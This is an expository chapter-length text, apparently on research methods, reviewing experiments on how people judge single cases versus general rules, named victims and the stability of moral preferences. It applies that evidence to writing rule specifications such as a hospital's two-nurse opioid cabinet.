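"Murderers should be executed" resembles "birds fly", which a speaker can say sincerely while knowing that penguins don't. If respondents hear a rule this way, they are agreeing to a claim about typical murders, and the case of an abused wife who poisons her husband doesn't refute it. Hood thinks something similar happens in these surveys, and that the word "murder" probably brings to mind a grave and rare kind of crime. In Singapore, 72% supported the death penalty "in general", but 92% did when the question mentioned intentional murder.

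In a Taiwanese survey that Hood describes, 85% of people opposed abolishing the death penalty. When given specific cases, 83% chose death for someone who had raped and murdered a ten-year-old girl, but only about a third chose it for a young unemployed man who had killed a householder during a burglary. Most opponents of abolition could have been thinking of a crime like the first one, in which case sparing the burglar would be consistent with their opposition.

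The explanation works less well for the 56% in Malaysia. Their interviewers had just said "everyone without exception", and anyone who meant "most murderers" could have chosen to let the judge decide. Perhaps they understood the word "everyone" but pictured only the worst murders when they answered. That would be an oversight, and an unfamiliar case is a good way to correct it. The distinction matters to an engineer because G(release → confirmed) mistranslated people's view from the start if they meant "typically". If they meant "always" but forgot about nights with one nurse, the formula was accurate and their view has changed.

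Neither version explains why 22% of Malaysian supporters spared the robber with two earlier prison terms, unless they had pictured murders worse than shooting a shopkeeper in the head for a small amount of cash. Researchers could check this by asking people, right after the general question, to describe the murder they had in mind.

### Choosing the cases

A Malaysian prosecutor confirmed that the twelve cases were quite typical of those that reach the country's courts. This guards against far-fetched stories but does not make the mix representative, because the survey balanced harsher and milder murders by design, and nothing suggests that real murders occur in the same proportions.

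The mix of cases had a large effect on the main result. Anyone who chose death in all three cases had to choose it in the mildest one. Only 18% of supporters in one half of the sample would execute the abused wife, and only 28% in the other half would execute the 19-year-old, so the share choosing death every time could be at most about 23%, whatever people thought of the other murders. Had the survey left those two cases out, at least 43% of supporters in the first half and 26% in the second would have chosen death every time. A researcher who wants to show that people reject a rule can nearly always do so by adding one sympathetic case.

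Averages also depend on the mix of cases. Malaysian respondents chose death in 43% of all their murder verdicts, with 55% in the harsher cases and 31% in the milder ones. The average would be 53% if nine in ten real murders resembled the harsher cases, and 33% if only one in ten did.

Interviewing more people would not make the average for murders in general much more certain, because the survey covers only six cases. About 770 people judged each murder, so the percentage for each is accurate to within about 3.5 points. But the six percentages range from 14 to 65. Even if the cases had been drawn at random from all Malaysian murders, the overall average would be uncertain by roughly 22 points in either direction.

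A fair sample starts from a list of the situations that the rule will govern. For the cabinet, the hospital could draw at random from all of the past year's opioid requests and describe each one selected in the same amount of detail. In most, the second nurse would arrive within two minutes and the dose would be correct. A few would resemble Maria's, and in a few others the second nurse would catch a serious mistake. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has a related worry about judges, who make rules while looking at the unusual disputes that reach court.

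Random selection, however, often misses rare exceptions. A situation that comes up once in a thousand requests has an 82% chance of being absent from a random sample of 200. The hospital should therefore include extra long waits and extra dosing errors, then give those cases less weight when it estimates how often people disagree with the rule. It should also report the verdict on each kind of case separately, since an engineer can't work out from an average which condition to write. A new AI system may have no past year of cases to draw from, so its designers have to guess which situations will arise and how often. Any estimate of how often people disagree with the rule then depends on that guess.

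## Experiments that ask about the same choice as a single case and as a rule

The murder cases in the Malaysian survey contained facts that the law ignored, such as years of abuse, so a respondent could support the law and spare an offender without contradiction. An experiment can rule out that explanation by keeping the facts the same. One group of people considers a single decision, and another a rule that requires the same decision whenever the same situation arises. A difference between support for the decision and support for the rule is a generality effect.

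In *Should you save the more useful?*, Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen (2021) looked for this effect in eight experiments with 2,310 people. In the first, a volcano has erupted on an island and there is time to rescue only one of two men. Allen is a doctor who performs life-saving heart surgery that very few people can do. Bob has been unemployed for a long time and is unlikely to find work. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), agreement with giving Allen priority averaged 5.28. Other respondents read about a government policy of first evacuating people who contribute more to society, with a similar doctor and unemployed person as the example. Their support averaged 3.80, just below the midpoint.

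The difference matters to an engineer because a specification contains only rules, so a single decision such as "Release Maria's dose tonight" can't go into the cabinet's formula. If people support single decisions more than the matching rules, a survey about Maria will overstate their support for the exception as a rule.

### Removing rival explanations

The two versions in the first experiment differed in several ways. In one, a private person made the decision, the two men had names, and the question was about "prioritising" Allen. In the other, a government made the decision, neither man was named, and the question was whether the doctor should live "rather than" the unemployed person. Later experiments removed these differences and then tested more specific explanations. The table shows average support on the 7-point scale.

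| Rule that people judged | Support for the rule | Support for the matching single decision |
|---|---|---|
| A government gives more useful people priority in a volcano rescue | 4.07 | 5.26 |
| A group of friends with a boat adopts the same rule | 4.49 | 5.09 |
| A hospital board adopts a similar rule for kidneys, with no patient waiting | 3.28 | 5.18 |
| The board adopts the rule to settle a case in front of it | 4.41 | 5.18 |
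| The board does the same, but the government will cancel the rule the next day | 4.09 | 4.97 |
| The rule covers only a doctor and an unemployed person who are otherwise alike | 3.91 | 5.10 |

People may simply distrust governments with life-and-death policies. Caviola and colleagues varied who was deciding and found no significant difference overall. But the gap for the friends was about half the size of the gap for the government, and not significant on its own. With only 250 people spread over four versions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of distrust. A third experiment found the gap again with other pairs (a firefighter and a telemarketer, a generous charity donor and a homeless person), in both the volcano rescue and a kidney shortage.

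Another possible explanation is that a single decision involves an emergency happening now, while a rule concerns an imagined one. So in the fourth experiment, some respondents read about a board that has two patients and one kidney and adopts a general policy to settle the case. Introducing the rule through a current case raised support for it by more than a point, to 4.41, but this was still almost 0.8 below support for the single decision. A hospital that asks about an exception straight after telling people about Maria may therefore get more support than if it asked without describing a case. However, a later experiment with a narrower rule found only a small difference between the two ways of introducing it (4.23 and 3.91), which could be due to chance.

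People may also fear that officials will misuse a rule later. To test this, the researchers told some respondents that the government would cancel any policy the board adopted after one day. Support was similar, at 4.22 for a lasting rule and 4.09 for a one-day rule. Caviola and colleagues take this as a sign that people object to such rules in principle and mention bad consequences as an afterthought. But the vignette also said the board did not know about the cancellation, so respondents could still object to the board trying to set a lasting policy, even if that policy never affected another patient.

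The result for the narrow rule is the hardest to explain away. Under this rule, whenever a doctor and an unemployed person both need the only available kidney, the doctor would from now on get it, provided their medical need is equal, they are otherwise similar and nothing else counts against it. Every case under the rule matches the single case, yet support was 3.91 for the rule and 5.10 for the single decision. In a version with a burning building, the figures were 3.68 and 5.08.

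Even here, the rule differs from the single case because it applies repeatedly. Under the rule, every unemployed person in the city knows in advance that a doctor will come first, while a single decision does not settle the next one. Someone who objects to that has a reason to answer the two questions differently.

Caviola and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people dislike trading lives against each other unless they must. In an emergency somebody has to choose, but a rule made in advance can look like a way of accepting shortages instead of preventing them. Respondents did rate a board that adopted the rule with no patient waiting as less trustworthy (3.09) than one that adopted it to settle a case (4.35). Similarly, a respondent who would release Maria's dose from the cabinet but rejects a one-nurse exception may think the hospital should hire another nurse. That is a sensible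 view, but the specification still has to cover what the cabinet does on nights when the ward is short of staff.

The effect extends beyond ranking people by their usefulness. In the last experiment, an overloaded lifeboat will sink unless someone goes overboard. Support for throwing one person out averaged 4.55 when it was a single decision and 3.69 when it was the cruise line's policy.

### Judging the decision and the rule side by side

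People who approve of a decision but reject a rule that would only repeat it may have a reason, or they may not have noticed the mismatch. Caviola and colleagues reasoned that anyone with a reason would still answer the two questions differently when they saw them together. In their seventh experiment, 298 people read about a fire in which only one of two people could be helped to escape. Some judged a single decision to save the more useful person, some judged a policy of doing so, and some judged both on one page, with the decision set in one city and the policy in another.

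| How people judged | Single decision | Rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 5.15 | 4.06 | 1.09 |
| Together | 4.57 | 4.33 | 0.24 |

The gap shrank by more than three-quarters but did not disappear. Support for the single decision fell significantly. Support for the rule rose from 4.06 to 4.33, a change small enough to be chance. Of the people who judged both, 75% gave them the same rating, 17% still favoured the single decision and 8% favoured the rule. On average, they rated the consistency of their two answers at 6.17 out of 7.

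Caviola and colleagues infer that part of the gap comes from factors that most people can't justify. Answers from the previous experiment support this inference. When the researchers asked people to explain why a proposal was unfair or might do harm, people typically gave replies such as "it is simply unfair" and "it can lead to a slippery slope". No type of reason came up only among people judging the rule.

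But different people judged the two questions when they were asked separately, so nobody knows how many individuals would have answered them differently. The 75% therefore can't be read as the share of people who gave up a difference they would otherwise have made. For example, a gap of 1.09 would appear if a little over a third of people rated the rule three points below the decision and everyone else rated them equally. Most people would then have had no difference to justify, and seeing both questions would have closed the gap for only about half of those who had one.

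The 17% who kept a gap kept a fairly large one. If the 8% who preferred the rule did so by one point each, the 17% must have preferred the single decision by nearly two points on average to produce the overall gap of 0.24. They may well have had reasons for this preference.

Seeing two similar questions on one page also encourages people to give matching answers. A person whose reason is hard to put into words may drop it to avoid looking inconsistent. A wish to match can't explain everything, though, since people could have raised their support for the rule, but on average they mainly lowered their support for the decision. On this subject, people seem to have held their verdict on the case less firmly than their view of the rule, at least over the few minutes a survey lasts.

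### Judges and educators

Philosophers had found similar gaps before. In *Paradoxo do abstrato e do concreto*, Almeida and Struchiner (2025) recount an experiment in which Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe where earlier events completely cause everything that happens. Most participants (86%) said that no one there could be fully morally responsible for their actions. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in that universe and burns his wife and three children to death so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% of them said that he was fully responsible. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong named this kind of result the abstract/concrete paradox.

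Legal training is supposed to keep the details of a concrete case from swaying judgment, since judges learn to apply a rule even when they dislike the result. *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox* (2020) tested this in Brazil. In the first experiment, 197 people, most with some legal training, judged four disputes. Some read them as general questions, some as particular cases without names, and some as the same cases with names and places. One dispute concerned a pupil who had passed the university entrance exam but lacked a legally required certificate because they had not finished school. People who read the named cases answered differently from those who read the general questions. A second experiment also found a difference between abstract and concrete versions among 44 federal judges, who averaged 20 years of legal experience.

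Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Do Formalist Judges Abide By Their Abstract Principles?*, repeated the experiment in Poland, where legal academics consider Polish judges more faithful to the letter of the law than foreign ones. The 341 participants were judges, law students and students of other subjects. The share of answers matching the researchers' prediction for concrete cases rose from 36% for general questions to 44% for cases without names and 48% for cases with names. Legal training did not reduce the effect.

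The Polish judges mostly handled civil and criminal cases, while all four disputes came from administrative law. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how experts answer in their own field, such as nurses judging opioid rules.

The overall figures also hide large differences between the disputes. The table gives the percentage of Polish participants who chose the expected answer.

| Answer | General question | Case without names | Case with names |
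|---|---|---|---|
| Let the state stop people from making choices that degrade them | 20 | 61 | 53 |
| Overrule the refusal to recognise exam results without a school certificate | 39 | 39 | 49 |
| Overrule the rejection of a police applicant with the wrong degree | 28 | 29 | 39 |
| Overrule the refusal to pay for a medicine that is not on the approved list | 60 | 50 | 51 |

The first dispute accounts for most of the effect. The averages for the other three are 42%, 39% and 46%. The percentages for individual concrete cases are accurate only to within about 13 points.

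That dispute was modelled on the complaint of Manuel Wackenheim, a performer with dwarfism who objected to France's ban on throwing him for entertainment. Matricardi (2025), in *Verdadeiras exceções. Almeida e Struchiner e a pesquisa experimental no direito*, points out that the general question was broad in the Brazilian original, on which the Polish version was based. Participants had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether courts should prevent people from making choices that may harm themselves but nobody else. Someone can answer "no" and still support a particular ban. So the largest gap in the study may come from comparing a broad question with a specific one, a problem the narrow kidney rule avoids.

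Studies of educators are closer to the hospital's situation, because schools have to run on rules and deal with individual students. In Kogut's *Public decisions or private decisions?* (2009), educators read about actual school dilemmas. They were more willing to change a policy or "bend the rule" when they saw the dilemma from one identified student's perspective than when they read it as a general problem. They also gave the school's needs less weight for an identified student than for an unidentified student or a group. This looks like a shift in weights, as when a respondent gives relief a weight of 0.2 when reading the cabinet rule and 0.7 when reading about Maria. Some of the shift may be the identified-victim effect, the reported tendency to help a specific person more than an unidentified one.

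### The direction depends on the subject

Concrete cases don't always make people more lenient, so a hospital can't simply adjust its results for leniency. The educators became more flexible about a specific student, and Malaysians spared murderers who would hang under the law they preferred. But Nichols and Knobe's respondents became harsher when they read about Bill, and Polish participants became more willing to let the state restrict a person's choices. For the medicine, support for the patient was about ten points lower in the concrete cases than in the general question, although that difference could be due to chance.

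Bystranowski and colleagues describe a study of civil disputes in which some students set a policy for a type of dispute and others decided a particular case between named parties. The students deciding a case chose remedies that were easier on the party who had caused the harm.

The pattern can reverse even within moral dilemmas. The philosopher Joshua Greene observed that students like the idea of maximising good outcomes in the abstract, then turn against it when they hear a counterexample. Respondents in the kidney and lifeboat experiments instead accepted the choice with the better outcome more readily in a single case than as a rule.

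Construal level theory predicts that people rely more on their central values when they think about something distant or abstract. Caviola and colleagues point out that the theory fits their results only if equal treatment is a more central value for most people than total benefit, and they know of no independent evidence for that.

No standard correction therefore works for verdicts on single cases. People who read about Maria will probably favour releasing the dose, and people who read about a patient who died after a nurse skipped the second check will probably favour waiting. The hospital has to test each proposed exception with both kinds of patient, both as a decision for tonight and as a rule for every night that meets the condition.

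### Excusing a person without changing the rule

In some studies, people may be answering a different question from the one the researcher had in mind. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri gave 329 American and Korean adults stories about people who break a rule through no fault of their own. In one, Shawn's speedometer shows 60 miles per hour, the legal limit, but he is driving at 65 because a mechanic has secretly tampered with the speedometer.

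Only 47% of participants said that the person in their story had broken the rule, but 69% said that the person had "unintentionally" broken it. A third contradicted themselves by saying both that the person had not broken the rule and that the person had broken it unintentionally. Just 17% thought the person deserved blame. In earlier studies, when the story contained no excuse, nearly everyone agreed that the person had broken the rule.

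One explanation from that earlier work is that people say "no, he didn't break the rule" to mean "I don't blame him". A single yes or no doesn't let them both acknowledge the breach and excuse it, but the word "unintentionally" does. Turri thinks this explanation is incomplete, because 31% denied even an unintentional breach. Some of these people may be so committed to punishing rule-breakers that they can't admit a blameless person broke a rule.

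A hospital could easily mistake such an excuse for an exception. Suppose a nurse overrides the cabinet and gives Maria her dose alone, and most respondents say she did not break the two-nurse rule. They may only mean that the hospital shouldn't discipline her. The hospital can address that in its disciplinary policy without changing the formula. An exception in the specification would change what the cabinet does on every similar night, including nights when a less careful nurse is on duty. Researchers should therefore ask separately whether the nurse deserves blame and whether the cabinet should open.

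### When a case brings out a rule's purpose

People may also understand a rule as more than its wording. In 1958, the legal philosopher Hart used a ban on vehicles in a park to argue that a rule's text settles the clear cases. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with the example of a working truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. If the ban exists to keep visitors safe, the truck does not threaten its purpose, so someone can support both the ban and the memorial without having changed their mind.

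Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested how far people reason this way. They gave 200 volunteers rules such as "no shoes in the house", whose purpose is to keep the floor clean. 93% called an action a violation when it went against both the wording and the purpose, 62% when it went against only the wording (such as trying on brand-new shoes indoors), and 22% when it went against only the purpose (such as walking in with muddy bare feet). The wording mattered more than the purpose, but both affected people's judgments.

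The weight people gave to a rule's wording relative to its purpose depended on what else the survey asked. In a later experiment with 364 people, respondents who were not asked about blame gave similar violation ratings to actions that broke only the wording (3.46 on a 7-point scale) and actions that broke only the purpose (3.54). When the survey also asked whether the person was morally blameworthy, the rating for breaking only the wording rose to 4.58, while the rating for breaking only the purpose stayed about the same, at 3.45. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that when people can express blame separately, they take the question about violation to be about something else. This fits the results about Shawn.

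It also complicates the experiment with the two cities, where a second question may again have changed what people took the first to mean. Respondents who saw one city's policy next to the other city's single decision may have started to treat the decision as a policy too. If so, their lower support for the decision would not be a correction of their earlier view.

Matricardi distinguishes three kinds of departure from a rule. A mother has a rule that her son must stay at home at weekends if he gets a bad mark. If she gives in because he looks sad, and can't reconcile that with her other beliefs, she violates her rule. If she sends him outside because the house next door catches fire, she has found a genuine exception she had not thought of. The third kind is an exception the speaker had in mind all along. People who say that lying is wrong usually know they would lie in some situations,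 so they don't contradict themselves when one comes up. Matricardi argues that the abstract/concrete experiments count all three as the same paradox.

A rule's purpose can explain only some of the gaps. It can't account for the narrow kidney rule, because the rule and the single decision have the same purpose and cover the same kind of case. It also doesn't fit the Polish results well. The specific versions gave no names, but they said that the pupil had excellent exam results and that the police applicant had done very well in the selection tests. Both facts suggest that the applicants had the abilities the missing qualifications were meant to guarantee. Yet support for them was 39% and 29% respectively, almost exactly the same as for the general questions.

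The purpose of the cabinet's two-nurse rule supports an exception for doses that a pharmacist has already checked and sealed, but not for severe pain. Releasing Maria's unchecked dose goes against both the rule's wording and its purpose. If a respondent still thinks that relieving her pain is worth the risk, the hospital should ask whether they would accept it for every patient in the same position.

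## Experiments on named victims and vivid detail

A respondent who would release Maria's dose, but not the dose of every patient in her position, may be reacting to Maria herself. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the death of a particular person stirs "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", and that most of this disappears when the death is a statistic. The standard example of this identified-victim effect is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. Strangers sent more than $700,000, which could have saved many other children if spent on preventive care.

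A story like hers differs from a statistic in at least four ways, and a vignette can differ in the same ways. The table shows each difference for the opioid cabinet.

| What changes | Version without it | Version with it |
|---|---|---|
| It is already settled who is affected | Some patient will need a dose tonight while one nurse is on the ward | A patient needs a dose now and one nurse is on the ward |
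| The person has a name or a picture | "A patient" | "Maria" |
| One person replaces many | Forty patients a year wait twenty minutes for a dose | One patient is waiting twenty minutes for a dose |
| The description is vivid | The patient is in severe pain | The patient is gripping the bed rail and can't finish a sentence |

Some of these changes could be relevant to the rule. A patient who can't finish a sentence may be in worse pain than "severe" suggests. But Maria's name doesn't affect whether her dose is correct.

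### Settling who is affected

The effect of naming a victim is hard to study because readers may respond to the sex, age or background that the name suggests. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by varying only whether the recipient had already been chosen.

In the first experiment, students received $10 each in tokens, and half of them lost everything by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could give some of it to a student who had lost it, known only by a number. Some drew that number just before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just after. Nobody learned whose number it was. Students who drew the number before deciding gave an average of $3.42, and 46% of them gave at least half their money. Those who drew it afterward gave an average of $2.12, and 19% gave at least half.

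The second experiment used a real charity, Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for families in need. In Pittsburgh, 234 people earned $5 for an unrelated survey and then read a letter describing several families without naming them. Those told that the charity had already decided which family would get the next house gave an average of $2.93, compared with $2.33 among those told that it would decide later.

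These results are suggestive but not strong. The second only just reached statistical significance. In the first, the researchers assigned whole sessions of students to one version, so the 76 gifts were less independent than the analysis assumed. Small and Loewenstein also asked a separate group of students how sympathetic they felt towards the Habitat family, and the students gave similar answers for both letters. Although these students were not giving money, their answers leave the emotional explanation without direct support.

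If the effect is real, taking Maria's name out of the vignette won't remove it, because she is already in the bed, while a specification mostly covers patients who have not yet arrived. The same difference might explain part of the generality effect, since the doctor who needed a kidney in the single decision was already waiting for one.

### A name, a picture and a promise

The best-known experiments changed far more than that. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus five one-dollar bills to complete a survey, then handed them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. One version showed a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about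 Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

The two letters differed in all four ways listed in the table and in at least one other. Rokia's letter said that the money would go to her and change her life for the better. The other letter described hunger across several countries without saying what a few dollars could do about it. Someone who wants to make a noticeable difference has a reason to give more to Rokia, so the experiment can't show that her name more than doubled the gifts.

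Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. In this half, gifts averaged $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 after the statistics. The two averages were close because these participants gave less to Rokia than those who had not read the lesson. Gifts after the statistics were almost the same in both halves.

Small and colleagues tested whether participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that people give too much to children like Rokia. They told half of a new group of 99 participants that people react *less* strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and the average gift was between $1.00 and $1.43 in every version. In a third experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's letter cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In a fourth, people who had just done arithmetic gave Rokia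 less than people who had just answered questions about their feelings, but gifts from people shown the statistics did not differ significantly.

Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the corrected one. People may have given Rokia too much or the others too little. The researchers also expect that careful thought would sometimes make people more generous, for instance towards foreigners who arouse little sympathy at first.

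A hospital could run into the same difficulty if it warned respondents about the influence of names. Support for releasing Maria's dose might fall, bringing answers about the case and the rule into agreement. That could happen entirely because respondents cared less about Maria, without their thinking any more about the patients the second nurse protects. Something similar may have happened when people judged the fire rescue and the matching policy side by side, since on average they mainly lowered their support for the single decision.

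### Larger studies and a near-zero average

Most later attempts to repeat these findings have failed. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia study with hypothetical donations and found no identified-victim effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as a failure, with a partial eta squared of .000 (95% interval .000 to .003). Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for, once the other factors in the experiment are set aside. The upper end of the new interval is therefore about 0.3%, compared with the original estimate of 6%.

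The wider evidence also looks weak. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, report that Lee and Feeley combined 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of only .05 between identifying a victim and receiving help. One study with 12,802 participants had a correlation of .004. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the collection and found moderate evidence that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. After adjusting for this, they estimated the average correlation at .002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not.

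Lee and Feeley's average includes the groups in the Rokia study that had read the lesson, which was meant to remove the effect. It leaves out Small and Loewenstein's experiments with the tokens and the Habitat letter, so the reanalysis doesn't test whether settling who is affected makes a difference. The results also varied a good deal. Before any correction for missing studies, the average correlation was .10 when the identified victim was one person and −.09 when it was a group.

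The first of those figures fits a claim Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov made in 2005. In an experiment with about 120 students in Israel, they found that providing a name, age and picture increased contributions for one sick child more than for a group of eight. Researchers call the preference for a single victim over several the singularity effect.

Majumder and colleagues repeated that experiment online with 2,003 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,835. Respondents imagined having earned $5 and chose how much to give towards an expensive drug. Contributions did not depend detectably on whether there was one child or eight, or on whether the children had names and pictures. Nor did names and pictures have a detectably larger effect when there was only one child.

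The researchers had changed several things. The Israeli students could choose any amount, while the Americans could give at most $5 and offered about $3 on average. In one version, over a third chose the maximum, which left little room for a name to raise donations. The pictures were also slightly distorted, and paid online workers may answer differently from students. But the limit on donations can't explain why ratings of distress and sympathy also showed no identified-victim effect. The use of imaginary money can't explain the missing effect either, because Kogut and Ritov's experiment had used it too.

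A better objection to Maier and colleagues' study is that it used imaginary money, while Rokia's donors had real dollar bills. But a hospital's survey would also be hypothetical. Respondents who answer "release" about Maria give up nothing, and many would probably answer online. The replications may therefore predict how her name affects survey answers better than the original study does.

In the American experiment, Majumder and colleagues gave some of the children common Russian names and described them as Russian. Respondents offered these children about a fifth of a standard deviation less than they offered American children or children without names. So identifying someone can affect answers by placing them in a group, even where identification alone makes no difference. This should still concern a hospital, because the name "Maria" may suggest a nationality or religion that another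 name would not.

### When the named person stands to lose

Donors can only help Rokia, but a decision about the opioid cabinet can also harm someone, so an experiment on ventilators is more relevant. In *Ventilator allocations*, Ritov and Garcia (2022) asked people to imagine running a hospital whose intensive care unit is full. A 35-year-old man will die without a ventilator, and the only way to give him one is to disconnect an 83-year-old man. In one version the men were named Joshua Frey and Jack Evers, and the researchers swapped the names between patients so that neither name could favour one side.

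The share of people who would give the ventilator to the younger man fell from 55.6% when the patients were unnamed to 42.6% when they were named. A hospital that followed the majority would therefore adopt opposite policies depending on whether the patients were named, which has nothing to do with either patient's chances.

Two further experiments found the same pattern on a 7-point scale, including when both men arrived together and nobody had to be disconnected. Across all three experiments, with 1,074 people, names reduced support for the younger man by about 11 percentage points. The 95% interval is 4 to 18 points, so the true effect could be quite small. Because the participants were online workers answering hypothetical questions, it is hard to attribute the failed replications to those two features alone.

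The second experiment also separated the effect of naming patients from the effect of knowing that particular patients are already affected. Support for the younger man averaged 4.28 when the two patients were in the hospital now but unnamed, 4.24 when the case was a possible future one, and 3.74 when the patients were named. If people were reluctant to disconnect a patient merely because he was a particular person already in the hospital, the first two averages should have differed. Their similarity is evidence against extending the result with the tokens to medical decisions, although one comparison isn't conclusive.

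Ritov and Garcia explain the effect of names by people's reluctance to harm someone who seems real to them. That reluctance can affect support for policies too. *Affirmative action and other group tradeoff policies* (2014), by Ritov and Eyal Zamir, reports five experiments on affirmative action in admissions and hiring. People supported a procedure less when they could identify the person it would disadvantage, even though the procedures compared did the same overall amount of good and harm.

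In the cabinet case, this bias would favour the exception, because respondents can identify only the patient who suffers if the drawer stays shut. Even after an unchecked dose has harmed someone, the staff may not know whether a second nurse would have caught the error.

### Names in law and policy

The same problem arises whenever one group of people writes rules and another applies them. In *Law and Identifiability*, Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut (2017) point out that legislators usually write rules for unidentified people, while judges rule on a person in front of them, so the two could reach different results on similar facts. In two experiments testing this, people chose milder penalties for identified offenders in minor matters such as littering in a park or breaking a contract.

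Identification can also make people harsher. In the economic game reported in *The Devil You Know* (2005), players who had shared their money could pay to punish players who had kept theirs. They punished identified wrongdoers more than unidentified ones, even when the identification conveyed nothing meaningful about the person.

Blanke and Twardawski suggest a way to reconcile these findings in their plan for an experiment, *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*. The players in the game had lost money because of the people they punished. A victim may be angrier at an identified offender, while an outsider may find it easier to see that offender's side. Consistent with this, they describe a sexual harassment experiment from Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir's *What's in a Name?* (2019), in which outsiders judged identified offenders more favourably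 and were less willing to support action against them. If this explanation is right, survey respondents will judge a nurse who overrides the cabinet more leniently when the nurse is named, but a patient who once received a wrong dose may judge that named nurse more harshly.

Lewinsohn-Zamir and Ritov, in *Harnessing the Identifiability Effect to Enhance Public Support for Redistributive Taxes*, report two experiments in which identifying one recipient, with minimal detail, could raise support for taxes that would benefit a group of anonymous people. A single person can therefore influence answers about a general policy, which is another reason for the hospital to show some respondents the general question without Maria's case.

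### Vivid detail

In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and found little support for the common assumption that gripping descriptions sway judgment. Vivid wording and pictures usually had no more influence than a plain presentation of the same information. Case histories did tend to persuade people more than statistics, but the two differ in much more than vividness.

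Later work has not given vividness a much larger role. Small and Loewenstein describe a 1997 study in which Karen Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible causes of the identified-victim effect. They found only weak support for vividness, for the idea that people care more about certain deaths than probable ones, and for the idea that people care more once the harm has happened. They found strong support for the fourth cause, the size of the group at risk. People are more disturbed by a disease that kills all 100 members of a small group than by one that kills 100 people spread across a country. An identified victim is a group of one, so helping that person solves the whole problem.

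This gives the hospital another version to test. "One patient waited twenty minutes" and "one patient in 3,000 waited twenty minutes" can describe the same night, but the second encourages respondents to think of the delay as tiny. Since neither wording is neutral, it would be sensible to give the same kind of figure for dosing errors as for delays, so that respondents don't see one harm as a person and the other as a fraction.

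Unlike Maria's name, the detail that she can't finish a sentence may tell respondents how severe her pain is, which could be why some change their answers. Researchers can test this by giving all respondents the same clinical pain score and adding the description for only half of them. If the description still changes the answers, the information about severity is unlikely to be the whole reason.

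### Testing the exception without the name

On average, naming a person who needs help seems to make little or no difference, so a name in the vignette isn't enough reason to discard a verdict. Most respondents who would release Maria's dose would probably do the same for "a patient in bed 4". But the ventilator results are a reason to check whether the verdict holds without the name, especially when opinion is evenly divided. A ten-point drop would leave a clear majority if support started at 80% but would turn 55% support into a minority.

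A hospital would need to test more people than it might expect. Suppose it shows the named version to 100 people and the unnamed version to another 100, and opinion is close to evenly split. The margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, which is larger than the effect in the ventilator experiments. Finding no significant difference among these 200 people would therefore not show that the name has no influence. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference, the hospital would need about 330 people for each version. For a 5-point difference, it would need almost 1,600 for each.

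If the answers differ, the difference is not necessarily an artifact, since some philosophers think that owing help to a particular person can be a reason. A third version of the vignette would name David, a patient harmed by an unchecked dose, instead of Maria. This would show how much the answers depend on who is named. If naming Maria raises support for the exception and naming David lowers it, the hospital shouldn't use either result to decide whether the cabinet may open for one nurse.

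## Studies that put the same case to the same person again

In most of the experiments on names and rules, different people saw different versions, so the results don't show whether any one respondent would give the same verdict on Maria next week. Testing that requires asking the same people the same questions repeatedly. The most detailed studies of this kind are about kidneys.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their details to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

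For each person and each repeated pair, they calculated response stability, the share of answers that match the person's most frequent one. Someone who picks the same patient in eight out of ten showings scores 80%, and the score can't fall below 50%. The table shows the second of their two studies, which analysed answers from 52 people who saw each repeated pair twice per session.

| Repeated pair | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
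|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the second uncontroversial pair, one patient would gain more years of life, could work more hours and was less overweight. In the second controversial pair, an underweight patient had waited longer and had an elderly dependent, while an obese patient would gain twice as many years of life. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time they saw each of the six pairs. The first study, with 19 people and simpler descriptions, found stability of 90% to 95% on the pairs meant to be controversial.

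Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design and the same measure with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient and less so when the details were evenly split.

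### What a stability score means

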